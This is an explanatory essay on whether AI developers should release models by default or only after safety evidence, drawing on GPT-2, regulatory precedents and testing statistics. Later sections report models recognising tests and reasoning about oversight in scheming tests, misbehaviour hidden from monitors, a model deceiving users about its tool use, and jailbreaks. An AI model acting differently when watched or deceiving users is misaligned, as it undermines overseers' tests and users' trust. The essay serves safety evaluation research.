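# Release by Default and Safety-Gated Release of AI Models

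## The two defaults and who has to prove what

A developer that has trained an AI model must decide whether to let other people use it. Often nobody is sure how dangerous the model is, so the decision depends on the default rule. Under *release by default*, the developer releases the model unless someone has shown that it is unsafe. Under *safety-gated release*, the developer holds the model until someone has produced specified evidence that it is safe enough. An early public argument over this choice concerned GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 but declined to publish in full.

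### The GPT-2 release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. The model could continue an opening line for several mostly coherent paragraphs, though it took a few tries to get a good sample. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training and a rough measure of a model's size. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI was releasing a much smaller version and withholding the full model, its training data and its training code. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. These were forecasts, and OpenAI called its decision an experiment, admitting that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected other researchers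 to be able to reproduce the model, but thought that withholding it would initially limit how many groups published something similar and allow more time for discussion.

Reactions were divided. The digital-rights group EFF took no side on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticised it for hinting at dangers without backing them up. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an open letter in the AI magazine The Gradient, asked for full publication, and a reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, defended the decision. Some other developers followed OpenAI's example for a while. OpenAI reported in its August update that the makers of GROVER, a similar model, had also held back their large versions.

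OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. (Its early posts give slightly lower counts for the three smaller models.) Between stages, it watched how people used the published versions and gave four research institutions access to the larger models or their outputs. When it released the May model, it considered, among other things, how soon others would build an equivalent, the demand for good uses, and what experts could infer about uses nobody could observe.

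*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the final report on GPT-2, describes how OpenAI looked for misuse. Its staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found no direct misuse of GPT-2, only people who talked about misusing it and showed little technical understanding. For spam and phishing, they found discussion but no code or documentation. They could not rule out misuse by skilled, well-funded groups, such as state-sponsored ones, because those groups are hard to observe.

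Evidence from the partners was mixed. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The scores rose from 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million model to 6.72 and then 6.91 for the two larger ones. OpenAI treated the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the largest model. But a group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got usable propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, a rate the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

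When OpenAI announced the last release, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. Its monitoring covered people who discuss their plans in public, and mostly concerned the smaller models, because OpenAI had not yet published the model it was deciding whether to release. The results gave OpenAI some reason to think releasing that model would be harmless, but fell well short of showing it. By then, other groups had released larger models, and OpenAI completed its staged release partly to give the field a complete test case.

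### The 2025 dispute

OpenAI returned to the episode in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It wrote that it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most mental work, to arrive in a single jump. If progress comes in a jump, developers can only practise for that moment, and they do so by treating present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI gave its handling of GPT-2 as the example. It now expected a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, and thought that developers could make the next one safe by learning from the current one in use. It called this iterative deployment, and concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The published wording may have been softened, because the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*,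 quotes the same passage as "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power".

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and an author of the GPT-2 report, objected publicly in remarks that Nolan (2025) collected for *Fortune* in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. He said the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, and that none of the caution rested on a belief in a sudden jump. His larger complaint was that the passage seemed to set up "a burden of proof" under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them" and otherwise keep shipping. He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

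Brundage has the stronger argument about the history. OpenAI's stated reasons in 2019 were fake news, impersonation and spam, none of which depends on how AGI will arrive. Its May 2019 update describes staged release as a way to "evaluate the impacts of release after each stage", which is close to what the company later called iterative deployment. His evidence about the rule itself is weaker. OpenAI never wrote that a concern needs overwhelming proof. In the same post, it promises tests before deployment and accepts that the risks of some future model may outweigh its benefits. Brundage inferred a default from the tone of a passage, as he acknowledges by writing "it feels as if".

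Experience also supported OpenAI's side. In an earlier review of its commercial service, OpenAI reported that misuse often differed from what it had feared most, and that it could not have learned as much from research alone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures found during limited internal use that its pre-deployment tests had missed. The company took this as support for iterative deployment, although it is also a reason to have less confidence in a model that passes those tests.

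GPT-2 has apparently done no harm, but Mowshowitz argues that the 2019 concerns look silly only in hindsight. Nobody knew then what the full model would do, and, on this argument, the point of releasing a model in steps is to find out while the developer can still shut it down. That seems right. Holding a model back may have been a sound decision given what the developer knew at the time, even if it proved unnecessary, and a release that did no harm may still have been reckless. Because the two defaults are rules for deciding before the outcome is known, it is fairer to judge them by what developers could know at that point.

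### Release, burden of proof and the two errors

From here on, *release* means making a model usable by people outside the team that built it. GPT-2 was released in several forms. OpenAI gave research partners copies under a non-commercial agreement or let them generate text through a secure interface, and later published the weights (the model's parameters) for anyone to download. A developer can also run the model on its own computers and sell access, limit access to trusted users, or let its other staff use it. A developer may apply different defaults to different forms, such as withholding the weights while selling access.

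The side with the *burden of proof* must produce evidence, and loses if the evidence is insufficient. Under release by default, the burden is on whoever wants to stop the release, such as a safety researcher inside the company, an outside tester or a government. Under safety-gated release, it is on whoever wants to release the model, usually the developer. How much evidence is enough is a separate question, which lawyers call the *standard of proof*. Brundage's complaint was about both, because he thought the passage placed the burden on people with concerns and then set the standard at "overwhelming". The distinction matters in practice because a safety gate with a standard that any model can meet will work much like release by default.

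Whichever default applies, a decision can come out in four ways.

| | The model is in fact safe enough | The model is in fact unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer releases it** | Correct release: people get the benefit | *Harmful release*: people suffer the harm |
| **The developer holds it** | *Needless hold*: people lose the benefit | Correct hold: the developer prevents the harm |

A developer can err by releasing a harmful model or by withholding a model needlessly. No rule can prevent both errors when the evidence is imperfect. Demanding more evidence before releasing models will lead to fewer harmful releases but more needless holds, and demanding more evidence before withholding them will have the opposite effect.

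The choice of default affects the decision only when evidence is missing or inconclusive. Suppose two developers agree on the probability that a model is unsafe. The one that releases by default withholds the model only if that probability is high, say above 90%. The one with a safety gate releases it only if the probability is low, say below 5%. (Both thresholds are invented for the example.) At 2% both developers release the model, and at 97% both withhold it. At 40% the first releases it and the second withholds it. They also decide differently when nobody has tested the model, because nobody has then shown it to be either safe or unsafe.

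The cut-offs reflect a judgement about how bad each error is. Let *p* be the probability that a release would be harmful, *H* the harm from a harmful release, and *B* the harm from a needless hold. Holding is the better choice when *p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, or equivalently when *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*). A cut-off of 5% suits someone who thinks a harmful release is 19 times as bad as a needless hold, and a cut-off of 90% suits someone who thinks a needless hold is nine times as bad as a harmful release. A developer with reliable values for all three quantities would need no default, but developers rarely have them for a new model. In 2019, for example, OpenAI could not estimate how likely state propagandists were to use GPT-2 or how much harm they might do with it.

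### How other fields have chosen

Other fields settled the same question long before AI developers faced it, though not all in the same way. The quickest way to identify a rule's default is to ask what happens if nobody produces evidence.

The textbook answer in computer security conflicts with common practice. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists "fail-safe defaults" among eight principles for designing secure systems. Under this principle, the system refuses access by default, and whoever wants a file opened must give a reason to allow it. Saltzer and Schroeder gave two reasons for the principle. First, the designers of a large system will fail to think properly about some items, and it is safer if those items stay closed. Second, a faulty rule that grants permission tends to refuse someone access, which people notice quickly, whereas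 a faulty rule that lists exclusions tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed.

In practice, the default was often the opposite. Marcus Ranum's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005) puts "default permit" at the top of its list. In the early days of the internet, network managers blocked a few services they knew to be risky and let everything else through. Personal computers likewise ran everything unless an antivirus program knew it to be unsafe. The burden fell on the makers of the antivirus program, and any virus they had not yet catalogued ran. Ranum pointed out that a typical package tracked more than 75,000 viruses to protect a machine on which he used about 30 programs, and that a list of the 30 would have been easier to keep. His essay is a polemic, but he concedes that the stricter policy takes dedication and thought, which he says is why so few people adopt it.

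Only half of Saltzer and Schroeder's argument about mistakes carries over to AI models. A harmful release may well go unnoticed, as OpenAI's lack of visibility into state actors illustrates. But while a person wrongly locked out of a file knows she should have access, nobody learns that a withheld model was harmless unless someone releases it or builds its equivalent.

US chemicals law has used both defaults in turn. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 directed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to evaluate chemicals for "unreasonable risks" and to regulate them if warranted (Yen and Bowers, *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, 2021). *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act*, by the campaign group Toxic-Free Future, says that the law required no minimum safety data for a new chemical, and that the manufacturer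 could start production if the EPA took no action within its 90-day review period. More than 62,000 chemicals already in commerce stayed there without any such review (Bergeson and Engler, *TSCA Chemical Safety*, 2026).

The EPA therefore had to prove that a chemical was dangerous, but it lacked the means. Bergeson and Engler say that two of the law's worst defects were the EPA's limited power to make companies test their chemicals and statutory wording, narrowed further by a 1991 court ruling, that restricted its power to act on existing chemicals. ACC Docket, a trade magazine for corporate lawyers, judged the burden "almost impossible to overcome". Toxic-Free Future, which campaigns against toxic chemicals, is slightly less absolute, noting that the EPA blocked or restricted some new chemicals every year but let most through. These two sources have little reason to agree, so their agreement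 on the general effect makes it more credible. The same difficulty applies to AI, because whoever must show that a model is dangerous needs access to it, and the developer controls that access.

Congress reversed the default for new chemicals in 2016. Harvard EELP (2025), an environmental law programme, counts the "affirmative risk determination for new chemicals" among the major changes. Under the revised law, the EPA had to find that a new chemical was not likely to present an unreasonable risk before production could begin, so inaction by the EPA no longer allowed production to go ahead. But Congress still set no minimum data requirement. The European Union's 2006 REACH regulation is stricter on that point. Under Article 5, headed "No data, no market", a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with safety information or keep it off the market.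 However, the authorities do not have to declare a registered substance safe before anyone sells it.

Drug approval places the heaviest burden of proof on the manufacturer. Under the US law of 1938, a manufacturer had to submit evidence of safety, but it could begin selling a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised no objection within a fixed period, much as with chemicals under the 1976 act. Congress ended that in 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Since then, the manufacturer has had to show that a drug is safe and effective for its intended use and get the FDA's approval before selling it. If the manufacturer runs no trials, or the agency reaches no decision, the drug stays off the market. The manufacturer produces the evidence and the FDA judges it, whereas OpenAI did both for GPT-2, setting the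 conditions for each stage, gathering most of the evidence and deciding when it was good enough.

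## Why safety is harder to show than harm

Drug manufacturers support their safety claims with clinical trials. AI developers rely mainly on tests of the model, which are much better at revealing failures than at ruling them out. If a tester can repeatedly get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the model can fail in that way. But even after the model refuses 10,000 such requests, the next one might still succeed. Passing many tests puts a probable upper limit on how often a model fails, but it cannot prove that the model never will.

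### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose that a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, and that testers try *n* requests drawn at random from the kind it will receive in use. The chance that one request goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

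(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true failure rate were higher than that, a clean record would occur less than one time in 20. Statisticians therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than 3/*n*.

After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as three in 10,000. On a service that handles 100 million requests a day, that would mean about 30,000 failures daily. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests have not shown that. To bring this upper limit down to one failure a day, testers would need 300 million tests without a failure.

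Even many clean tests would not settle the questions regulators care about most. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes making developers prove that their risks are acceptably low. As an illustration, it suggests that a regulator might tolerate a 1-in-100,000 risk of a major threat to global security from biological weapons made with AI. This is the probability of a catastrophe, which depends partly on who uses the model and what they do with its answers. 300,000 clean tests would be enough to show a failure rate that low per request, but a developer can't measure the probability of a catastrophe by releasing the model repeatedly. The developer has to argue from the test results to that probability, in what the field calls a safety case.

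The limit of 3/*n* also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, which may not hold when attackers choose what to send. Suppose that one prompt in a billion gets past a model's safeguards. Ten thousand random tests have about a 1-in-100,000 chance of including such a prompt. An attacker who finds one by searching can reuse it and post it online, so the failure rate for this attacker may be close to 100%. Such a prompt is called a *jailbreak*, and developers look for jailbreaks by *red teaming*, a deliberate search for inputs that make the model fail.

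Red teaming finds failures that random testing would miss, but it gives no failure rate, because the testers are not sampling ordinary use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to both find rare failures and estimate their rate. The method generates prompts from a fixed artificial distribution, moves step by step towards the prompts that produce the worst answers, and tracks how probable those prompts were under the original distribution. With as few as 200 tests, it could estimate how often a model produces extremely long answers. However, the estimates varied substantially with the choice of distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as failure rates in real use.

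### Forecasting rare failures

Because developers cannot run hundreds of millions of tests before each release, researchers have tried to extrapolate from fewer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model's answers vary, so a question it refuses once may get a harmful answer on the thousandth try. The researchers called the chance that a given question produces the harmful behaviour its *elicitation probability*. In a test with one answer per question, a question with a 1-in-10,000 chance looks the same as a harmless one, but a tester who measures the probability can tell them apart.

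Most of the danger comes from the few riskiest questions, and the more questions people ask, the riskier the worst of them will be. Jones and colleagues took the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test and used extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, to predict how the highest would grow as more questions were asked. According to the theory, maximums follow one of three patterns under fairly general conditions. The researchers assumed the Gumbel pattern, in which −ln(−ln *p*) for the riskiest of *n* questions rises in roughly a straight line with ln *n* once *n* is large.

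In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 questions has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1-in-10,000 chance. This tenfold increase in questions divides −ln *p* by 1.5, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the straight line holds, each further tenfold increase divides it by 1.5 again. At 100,000 questions it is about 4.1, so the riskiest question has a 1.7% chance, or roughly 1 in 60, of producing the harmful answer. A test that took one answer to each of the first 1,000 questions would almost certainly have found no harmful answers.

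To test such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, forecast the worst case from a small share of them and checked the forecast against the rest. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the question counts they tried, the forecast for the riskiest question was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. This improvement is important because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

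Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute, but a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment on complete answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest question would succeed more than half the time. All the questions came from the same source as the test questions, and none came from an attacker who changed tactics after a refusal. The longest extrapolation was by a factor of 1,000, whereas popular services handle billions of requests a day. The method therefore helps with scale but does not account for attackers who adapt.

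*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) has since applied the same forecasting approach to training agents, to make their worst cases easier to predict from a small sample. The more useful successor for release decisions is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI. The researchers took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the release, the researchers ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compared the rates. They did this for several releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations in all.

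The simulation was good at predicting the direction of change. In the 13 comparable cases where a misbehaviour's rate changed by at least half, it correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 (92%), compared with seven (54%) for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. It was less good at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they expect engineers to be able to reduce.

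Even an audit of this size cannot reliably detect rare failures. With about 700,000 conversations, Williams and colleagues could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in more than about 0.003% of them. (This is higher than the 0.0004% given by the 3/*n* rule because they assumed that their audit might overlook a behaviour that appeared fewer than ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once.) On a service with 100 million requests a day, a misbehaviour just below the 0.003% threshold could occur nearly 3,000 times a day. They also give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing it.

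### When a clean result is evidence

A clean result can still be good evidence of safety if a dangerous model would probably have failed the test. A test's *sensitivity* is the share of dangerous models it catches. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 60% of the dangerous ones but also fails 5% of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous models | Safe models | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
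| **Fail the test** | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| **Pass the test** | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |

Before the test, each model had a 10% chance of being dangerous. A pass reduces that to 40 out of 895, or about 4.5%, and a fail raises it to 57%. In general, if *q* is the probability of danger before the test, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, the probability of danger after a pass is *q*(1 − *s*) / [*q*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)].

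How a developer should act on the result depends on its default. In the earlier example, the developer with a safety gate and a 5% cut-off would hold an untested model and release one that passed. The developer with a 90% cut-off would release the model whether it passed, failed or was never tested. Because this test could never change its decision, that developer would have little reason to run it.

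If the test's sensitivity were below 55%, a model that passed would still have more than a 5% probability of being dangerous, and the gate would block its release. Adding a second test of the same quality helps only if it catches dangerous models that the first one misses. Passing both tests lowers the probability to about 1.9% if they miss models independently, but it stays near 4.5% if they miss the same models, however many such tests the developer adds.

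Developers seldom know the sensitivity of their tests, because measuring it requires a supply of models already known to be dangerous. *Affirmative safety* suggests a way round this for tools that inspect a model's internal reasoning: testers could be given 100 models that behave identically and asked to pick out the deceptive ones, without being told how many there are. Without a trial of that kind, developers making a real release decision have no measured figure like the 60% in the example, and people who agree about every test result can still disagree about how strongly a pass indicates that a model is safe.

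### Why tests miss dangerous behaviour

One reason is that testers do too little *elicitation*, the work of bringing out what a model can do. Asking each question once is a weak form of it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions, without any jailbreak, to five small, safety-trained open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once, 1.6% of the questions got a harmful answer, but 74.0% got at least one when it answered each question 10,000 times. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6% with one answer per question but reached 63.9% with 10,000, so asking once did not reveal the difference between the two models. Innocent rewordings of a question could also change the risk by several orders of magnitude.

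These figures probably overstate the danger somewhat. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and with 10,000 answers per question, even a judge that rarely errs could wrongly count a question as having produced a harmful answer. Results for small open models also may not apply to the largest ones. But the gap is wide enough to show that a low failure rate on single answers is a poor predictor of what a persistent user could get.

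A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, which is a harder problem because it could affect many tests at once. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests *evaluation awareness*. Williams and colleagues showed separate copies of GPT-5.2 records of the model's work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For each type of test, the copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

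A model that recognises a test distorts the result only if it acts on that recognition. Williams and colleagues found some evidence that this happens. In tests of whether GPT-5.2 would scheme or cheat, the model reasoned about the oversight process in 62% to 76% of runs, against 0.12% of real conversations. An automated monitor judged that such reasoning affected the model's decisions more often in these tests than in the simulated conversations. This judgement does not establish how the model would have behaved had it suspected nothing. On all three of the study's measures of awareness, the rate in the simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate, which is a strong argument for building tests from real use.

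Later models still have this problem. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the developer's published report on the model's tests and risks), Anthropic called rates of evaluation awareness "significant, and not always verbalized". A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning cannot catch the model's suspicion that it is being tested if the model never writes it down. OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests show about GPT-6 Astra, and reported that Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

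Researchers are still working out how to measure the effect. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores how reliably a model recognises tests and how recognisable each test is, so that developers can replace the most obvious ones. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, distinguishes noticing a test from changing safety-related behaviour. It argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness the researchers measured.

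Tests also tend to be shorter and simpler than real work. OpenAI concluded that tests should match the length of real tasks after its tests missed failures that a long-running model made in internal use. Matching real tasks is difficult for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. A single job can involve hundreds of steps that depend on files, websites and other systems, and an unreleased agent tested on live systems could leak data or break something.

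Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses instead. They then asked a judge model to pick the real record from pairs of one real and one simulated record. At first the judge picked the simulated record as the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. These were coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff, for which the researchers had complete copies of the code. The method may not work as well for an agent that spends money or negotiates with strangers.

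When a developer discovers that its tests missed something, it should also place less trust in earlier passing results. Anthropic did this in the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, raising its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving models in cybersecurity evaluations.

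### Why harm is hard to prove too

People who have to prove that a model is dangerous also face difficulties. A reproducible failure shows what a model can do, but showing that people will come to harm takes further evidence. Outsiders also have less data. Williams and colleagues got their best evidence from private records that only the developer holds. When they repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the typical error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the method picked the better-behaved of two models only 64% of the time.

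Biological weapons are the clearest case. AI models score well on written tests of virology, but a beginner also needs manual skill and judgement to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI gives beginners real help in the laboratory, which researchers call *uplift*. Of the 153 participants, who had little or no laboratory experience, 77 could use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

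The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group succeeded more often at four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample.

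Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have moderately reduced the chance of success, had no effect, or more than doubled it. They put the probability that AI helped at 85.5%. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

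Someone who favours release can point to the main result, that beginners who used AI models for eight weeks finished no more often than those who did not, even though the models ran without misuse classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers). Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the pooled estimate makes uplift of more than about 2.6 times unlikely. Someone who favours holding models back can use the same estimate to argue that AI probably helped and that a doubling of success remains possible.

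The statistics favor the second reading, because the trial was too small to detect a moderate effect. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but only 6.6% did. At that rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If we treat it as a test with 36% sensitivity and use the 10% starting probability and 5% false-alarm rate from the earlier example, a negative result reduces the probability of such an effect only from 10% to about 7%. The trial gives good reason to doubt that the models of the time turned many beginners into competent virologists, but that is a weaker claim than saying that they gave no dangerous help.

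Elicitation was imperfect here as well. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. More intensive use did not predict success at growing cells, so extra prompting might not have changed much. But a trained biologist, or a beginner with more practice or better software, might get more from the same models. On the other hand, the laboratory came fully equipped, and participants did not have to acquire materials or combine the tasks into one project, as a real attacker would have to. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk.

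The results are also specific to the models available between 26 June and 22 August 2025. Participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, since GPT-5 became available to them only on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. When Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session, they noted that newer systems designed for biology already made fewer errors in tasks the participants' models had failed at, such as analysing DNA sequences. Getting the same kind of evidence about a newer model would require running the trial again, with more participants. In the meantime, the developer would have to either leave the model as it is or, as a precaution, treat it as dangerous.

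## What each default costs, and the arguments for each

How much doubt a developer should accept depends on how bad each mistake would be. By the rule given earlier, it should release a model if *p*, the probability of harm, is below *B* / (*B* + *H*), where *B* is the loss from a needless hold and *H* is the loss from a harmful release. The model that passed its test still had a 4.5% chance of being dangerous. A developer that puts *H* at 10 times *B* has a cut-off of 1/11, or 9.1%, and should release the model, while one that puts *H* at 50 times *B* has a cut-off of 1/51, or 2.0%, and should hold it.

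The rule also implies that releasing a model with probability *p* of harm makes sense only if *H* is less than (1 − *p*)/*p* times *B*. The developer with a 90% cut-off would release a model that had a 40% chance of being harmful, which is reasonable only if a harmful release is less than 1.5 times as bad as a needless hold. Few people who favour release by default would say that about the worst risks. They are more likely to argue that the true probability is far below 40%, or that a developer can learn from a release and correct it. The rule leaves out this learning because it treats release as a single, final decision.

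### Waiting for better evidence

Suppose again that *H* is 10 times *B*. Releasing the model with a 4.5% chance of being dangerous now is worth 0.955*B* − 0.045 × 10*B* on average, or about 0.51*B*. The developer could instead spend a few months on a second test that is as accurate as the first and whose misses are independent of the first test's. Of 1,000 models like this one, 955 are safe and 45 are dangerous, and the second test would pass about 907 of the safe ones and 18 of the dangerous ones. If the developer releases the model only if it passes, the average value is 0.907*B* − 0.018 × 10*B*, or about 0.73*B*.

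So waiting can be better than releasing now even when releasing now is better than never releasing. In this example, waiting is better unless the losses from delay exceed about a quarter of the benefit. Economists call the gain from waiting an *option value*. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, draws on the principle that a firm should usually require more than a positive expected value before making an irreversible investment with uncertain returns.

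The gain from waiting depends on the release being hard to undo and on the delay producing evidence that could change the decision. A developer that could withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble would lose less by releasing it first and watching. A second test that missed exactly the same dangerous models as the first would add nothing, so waiting for it would have no option value.

### What formal models find

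How long to wait therefore depends on where new evidence comes from. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that it comes with time. In the paper's model, the sectors of an economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may cause a disaster, after which it does damage wherever it is in use, and some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, however many sectors have adopted the technology. A planner who cares only about average outcomes should let a sector switch once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck after a disaster.

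The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, go slowly, and speed up as confidence grows. In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability of disaster and assume that if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By their formula, 20 years without a disaster reduce the probability to about 8%, and 40 years reduce it to about 3%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster.

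In the model, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly if the damage from a disaster would exceed the technology's output. Damage grows with the technology's power, so faster improvement makes a disaster worse. Faster improvement also moves more of the total benefit into the distant future, so a short delay loses relatively little of it. If the damage would be smaller than the output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

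These periods follow from assumed numbers, so they are no guide to how long a developer should hold back a particular AI model. Acemoglu and Lensman also acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn about misuse, a possibility their model rules out. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that harm is discovered only through use. In its two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible uses in which it has been adopted.

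Adopting a technology can reveal whether it is harmful, which makes a large difference if people can then stop using it. Let *b* be the benefit per period, *d* the damage per period if AI proves harmful, and *δ* the weight on the second period. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below *b*/*d*. This equals *B* / (*B* + *H*), where *B* is *b* and *H* is the net loss from harmful AI, *d* − *b*. If adoption reveals the harm and people can reverse it, the cut-off rises to (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*). (Gans's January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs he gives imply a plus.) If the net loss is 10 times the benefit and *δ* is 0.9, the cut-off rises from 9.1% to about 16%. When the probability of harm is between those two figures, a planner should accept an expected loss in the first period to find out whether the technology is safe.

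If people cannot go back, full adoption in the first period is best only when the probability of harm is below *b* / [(1 + *δ*)*d* − *δb*], or 5% with the same numbers. Above that threshold, the planner should start with partial adoption, or with none if the probability is high enough. Gans compares his assumption about learning with Acemoglu and Lensman's by examining how the chance to learn changes first-period adoption.

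| | People can reverse adoption | People cannot reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| **Only use reveals harm** | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if the planner would have adopted anyway; possibly faster if not |
| **Time alone reveals harm** | No change | Adopt more slowly if the planner would have adopted anyway; no change if not |

Each assumption about learning holds for some harms. A laboratory trial can measure how much an unreleased model helps beginners with virology. But Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's paper, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. Gans's model suits harms like these, which appear soon after adoption and do damage that society can bear. It is much less suited to a rare catastrophe, because years of ordinary use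 may produce no clear evidence of the danger before the catastrophe happens.

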